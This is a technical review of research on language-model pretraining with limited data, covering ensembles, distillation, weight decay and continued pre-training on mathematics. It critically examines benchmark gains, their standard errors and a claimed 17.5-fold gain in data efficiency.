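The paper reports a gain of "over 9%" for the best ensemble and 7% for the distilled model, both in percentage points relative to the best standard model. As a proportion of that model's accuracy, the gains are 16% and 12%.

Each average has a standard error of about 0.7 points, so the difference between two models has a standard error of about 1 point. Both gains are far larger than that. However, these standard errors reflect only the limited number of questions, not variation between training runs.

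For the conference version, Kim and colleagues added four tests. Across all seven, the gains shrink to 6.9 points for the best ensemble and 4.8 for the distilled model, partly because two of the new tests are too hard for models this small. On ARC-Challenge, no model reached the 25% expected from guessing, and on WinoGrande, where guessing gives 50%, all scored between 49% and 53%. On LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage, accuracy rose from 23% for the best standard model to 34% for the best ensemble.

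### When loss and accuracy disagree

Among the standard models, the 600M-parameter model had the lowest loss but also the lowest average on the three tests, at 53.4%. That is about two standard errors below the 300M model's average, so the difference could be due to chance.

The ensemble members are a clearer exception. A single 300M member, deliberately overfitted, has a loss of 3.71, compared with 3.57 for the best regularised 300M model, but they score almost the same on the benchmarks (58.5% and 58.4%). The 600M standard model's loss is only 0.04 nats higher than the overfitted member's, but it scores five points lower.

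Kim and colleagues found that overfitting takes about twice as many epochs to appear on the benchmarks as in validation loss. Overconfidence may explain the delay. It raises the loss sharply wherever the model is wrong, but a multiple-choice score depends only on which answer gets the highest probability.

Over a wider range of models, validation loss is a good guide to benchmark performance. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* compared models of several sizes, trained with different ways of stretching a limited corpus. Their benchmark results all fell on a single curve when plotted against validation loss. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) tested models with 153 million to 1.5 billion parameters on eight benchmarks. The scores were much noisier than the loss, but where they had a clear optimum, it was at a batch size of about 64, as it was for loss.

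Small differences in loss are harder to detect. When Chen and colleagues altered the training text, every alteration raised average accuracy above the baseline's 41.0%, but the ranking by accuracy differed from the ranking by loss. A difference of 0.05 nats in loss corresponded to only 1 or 2 points of accuracy, too little to rank methods reliably with models of 150 million parameters.

#### q0 and masking

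The gains from q0 and masked-input regularisation are in this harder range. On the three tests in the table, the eight-model baseline in *q0* averaged 64.4%, q0 with 256 epochs averaged 65.7%, and q0 with 960 epochs averaged 66.0%. The errors are 1.0 to 1.3 points on each test and roughly 0.7 points on the average. The 1.3-point advantage at 256 epochs is therefore weak evidence on its own, although it agrees with the lower loss.

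*q0* also converts the 66.0% into a data efficiency of 16, using the accuracy of nanochat models trained on different amounts of text. The accuracy of those models is nearly flat in this range and dips slightly between 1.0 and 1.2 billion tokens. Moving q0's score by one standard error changes the 16 to about 13 or 18.

*Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* reports that a 1.4B model trained with masked-input regularisation did better than the unmasked model on six of eight measures. The largest gain was on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, where the score rose 10.2 points, from 45.1% to only 55.3%. Guessing would be expected to score 50%. A model could gain this much by changing how often it answers "yes", without understanding the passages any better.

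The next largest gain was 2.2 points on SciQ, from 57.8% to 60.0%, which is about one standard error of the difference. The other differences are smaller relative to their standard errors. Masking lowered this model's loss by only 0.03 nats, so the results of Chen and colleagues suggest a gain of only about one point. The paper calls these tests a "coarse capability check".

### Reasoning, recall and later training

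Models trained on a few hundred million tokens are too weak for most tests of reasoning or factual knowledge. In *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, accuracy was close to guessing on GSM8K (school mathematics problems), TriviaQA (general knowledge) and HumanEval (programming). The study instead measured the probability each model gave to the correct answer. This probability rose steadily as validation loss fell, but a model can give the correct answer a higher probability and still fail to produce it.

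The benchmarks above also test models straight after pre-training, whereas developers usually fine-tune a model, training it further on examples of the task. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* found that the best weight decay for pre-training can be higher when the goal is a good model after fine-tuning. The study fine-tuned models on six sets of problems that require step-by-step reasoning:

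| Model | Tokens per parameter | Decay with lowest validation loss | Decay with best results after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-style, 0.5B and 1B | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama 2-style, 4B | 20 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| OLMo 2-style, 1B | 20 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| OLMo 2-style, 1B | 140 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

In four of the five cases, a model with a higher validation loss did better after fine-tuning. Strong weight decay may therefore be more useful than the loss suggests. However, these models did not train on a small, heavily repeated corpus, and the study did not test ensembles or distillation.

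Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, can also reveal differences that earlier tests miss. In *OctoThinker*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained Llama models on additional mathematical text before reinforcement learning. More of this text improved the final results, but tests run before reinforcement learning often did not show the improvement.

### Continued pre-training on mathematics

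Small models trained from scratch can't be used to test whether the methods improve mathematical reasoning, so Kim and colleagues used a larger existing model, Meta's Llama 3.2 3B, which has 3 billion parameters. They trained it further (continued pre-training) on 4 billion tokens from a corpus of mathematical web pages containing about 73 billion, and compared the results with training on the whole corpus.

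The paper calls the corpus MegaMath-Web-Pro, but according to Wang and colleagues, that corpus has only 13 billion tokens. The size given in the paper matches MegaMath-Web-Pro-Max, which has 73.8 billion. Wang and colleagues made the larger corpus by having a 70-billion-parameter Llama model clean up web pages, so even the 4 billion tokens include text cleaned up by a much stronger model.

The starting point was Wang and colleagues' training settings. Kim and colleagues then reduced the batch from 512 sequences to 64, repeated the text for four epochs, and averaged the predictions of up to eight models. The table gives accuracy in per cent on GSM8K, MATH (competition problems) and MathQA (multiple-choice problems):

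| Training | GSM8K | MATH | MathQA | Published average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (Llama 3.2 3B) | 28.23 | 6.90 | 35.07 | 24.25 |
| 4B tokens, default settings | 38.44 | 14.38 | 38.96 | 30.59 |
| Smaller batch | 44.50 | 17.64 | 41.31 | 34.48 |
| Smaller batch, four epochs | 44.05 | 19.74 | 42.58 | 35.82 |
| Ensemble of two such models | 49.28 | 21.84 | 45.12 | 38.79 |
| Ensemble of four | 51.80 | 23.04 | 46.06 | 40.35 |
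| Ensemble of eight | 52.99 | 23.50 | 45.26 | 40.58 |
| All 73B tokens, one model | 49.51 | 23.40 | 44.79 | 39.23 |

Some of the published averages do not match the scores beside them. The three scores for the original model average 23.40, not the published 24.25, and those for four epochs average 35.46, not the published 35.82. These errors are too small to affect the main comparison.

### The 17.5-fold claim

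The ensemble of eight did better with 4 billion tokens than one model did with 73 billion. In the first version of their paper, Kim and colleagues described this as a 17.5-fold improvement in data efficiency. The figure fairly describes the gain over the default recipe, which would need at least the whole corpus to match the ensemble, but that recipe is a weak baseline.

About half of the ten-point gain over the default settings came before ensembling. The smaller batch added 3.9 points, four epochs added 1.3 and averaging eight models added 4.8. The default run on 4 billion tokens, with sequences of 8,192 tokens, has only about 1,000 steps, at a low learning rate. The smaller batch allows eight times as many steps on the same text, so much of its benefit may come from correcting a run that had too few steps.

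Kim and colleagues tuned the learning rate for the run on the full 73 billion tokens but left the batch at 512 sequences. That run finished 1.35 points behind the ensemble, so a third of the gain that the smaller batch brought on 4 billion tokens would close the gap. The gain might be smaller on the full corpus, because that run already has about 17,500 steps. Without a run that uses the smaller batch there, the experiment can't show how much text the ensemble saves over a well-tuned single model. The scores also have no error bars.

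Training compute does not explain the ensemble's advantage. Four models trained for four epochs process 64 billion tokens in total, less than the single model trained on the full corpus. Their ensemble still scores 1.1 points higher than that model. Using eight models raises the total to 128 billion tokens but adds only another 0.2 points.

The 17.5-fold claim does not appear in the abstract of the ICLR version of Kim and colleagues' paper, and the experiment has moved from the main text to an appendix. The appendix repeats the claim with the same numbers and no further qualification.

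#### Why strong weight decay did not help

Kim and colleagues report that weight decay "was not helpful" in this experiment, but give no reason. The ratio of parameters to tokens is unlikely to be the reason, because a 3B model trained on 4 billion tokens has about the same ratio as their 150M model trained on 200 million tokens, which did best with a weight decay of 0.8 when trained from scratch.

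A more likely reason is that Llama had already learned a great deal from other text. Weight decay shrinks the original parameters as well as the new updates, and 4 billion tokens of mathematics cannot replace what is lost. The four-epoch run has about 30,000 steps with a peak learning rate of 0.00003. If the learning rate averages half its peak, a decay of 0.1 shrinks the original parameters by about 5% over the run. A decay of 0.8 would shrink them by about a third, and 3.2 by more than three-quarters. A penalty that pulled the parameters towards their original values instead of zero would avoid this problem, but the experiment did not include one.

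#### Averaging the parameters works here

Averaging the parameters of models trained from scratch had reduced accuracy almost to guessing. In continued pre-training, it worked slightly better than averaging predictions:

| Models averaged | Predictions averaged | Parameters averaged |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 38.79 | 38.91 |
| 4 | 40.35 | 40.98 |
| 8 | 40.58 | 41.34 |

Averaging the models' parameters probably works because all the models start from the same Llama parameters. The differences between averaging and ensembling are small and may be noise, but averaging gives a developer the ensemble's gain in a single 3B model, without distillation. This is the experiment's most useful result for anyone adapting an existing model to a small specialist corpus.

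### Use by developers

Kim and colleagues note that developers increasingly use distillation to train their best small models, and cite Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen3. The usual purpose is to transfer a larger model's abilities to one that takes less compute to run, which differs from distilling several equally small models trained on the same limited corpus. Kim and colleagues also cite Moonshot's Kimi K2 among recent work that uses synthetic text to improve data efficiency.

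*Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* describes a weight decay of 0.1 as the usual default in pre-training runs with known settings. Its examples run from GPT-3 in 2020 to the OLMo models of 2024, so they don't show whether developers have since adopted stronger decay. None of the examples shows a developer pre-training an ensemble on repeated text.

Developers who still have plenty of fresh text have little reason to do either. They may train on 2,000 times as many tokens as parameters to keep models small enough to run cheaply, according to Kim and colleagues. At ratios that high, stronger weight decay would probably raise validation loss.
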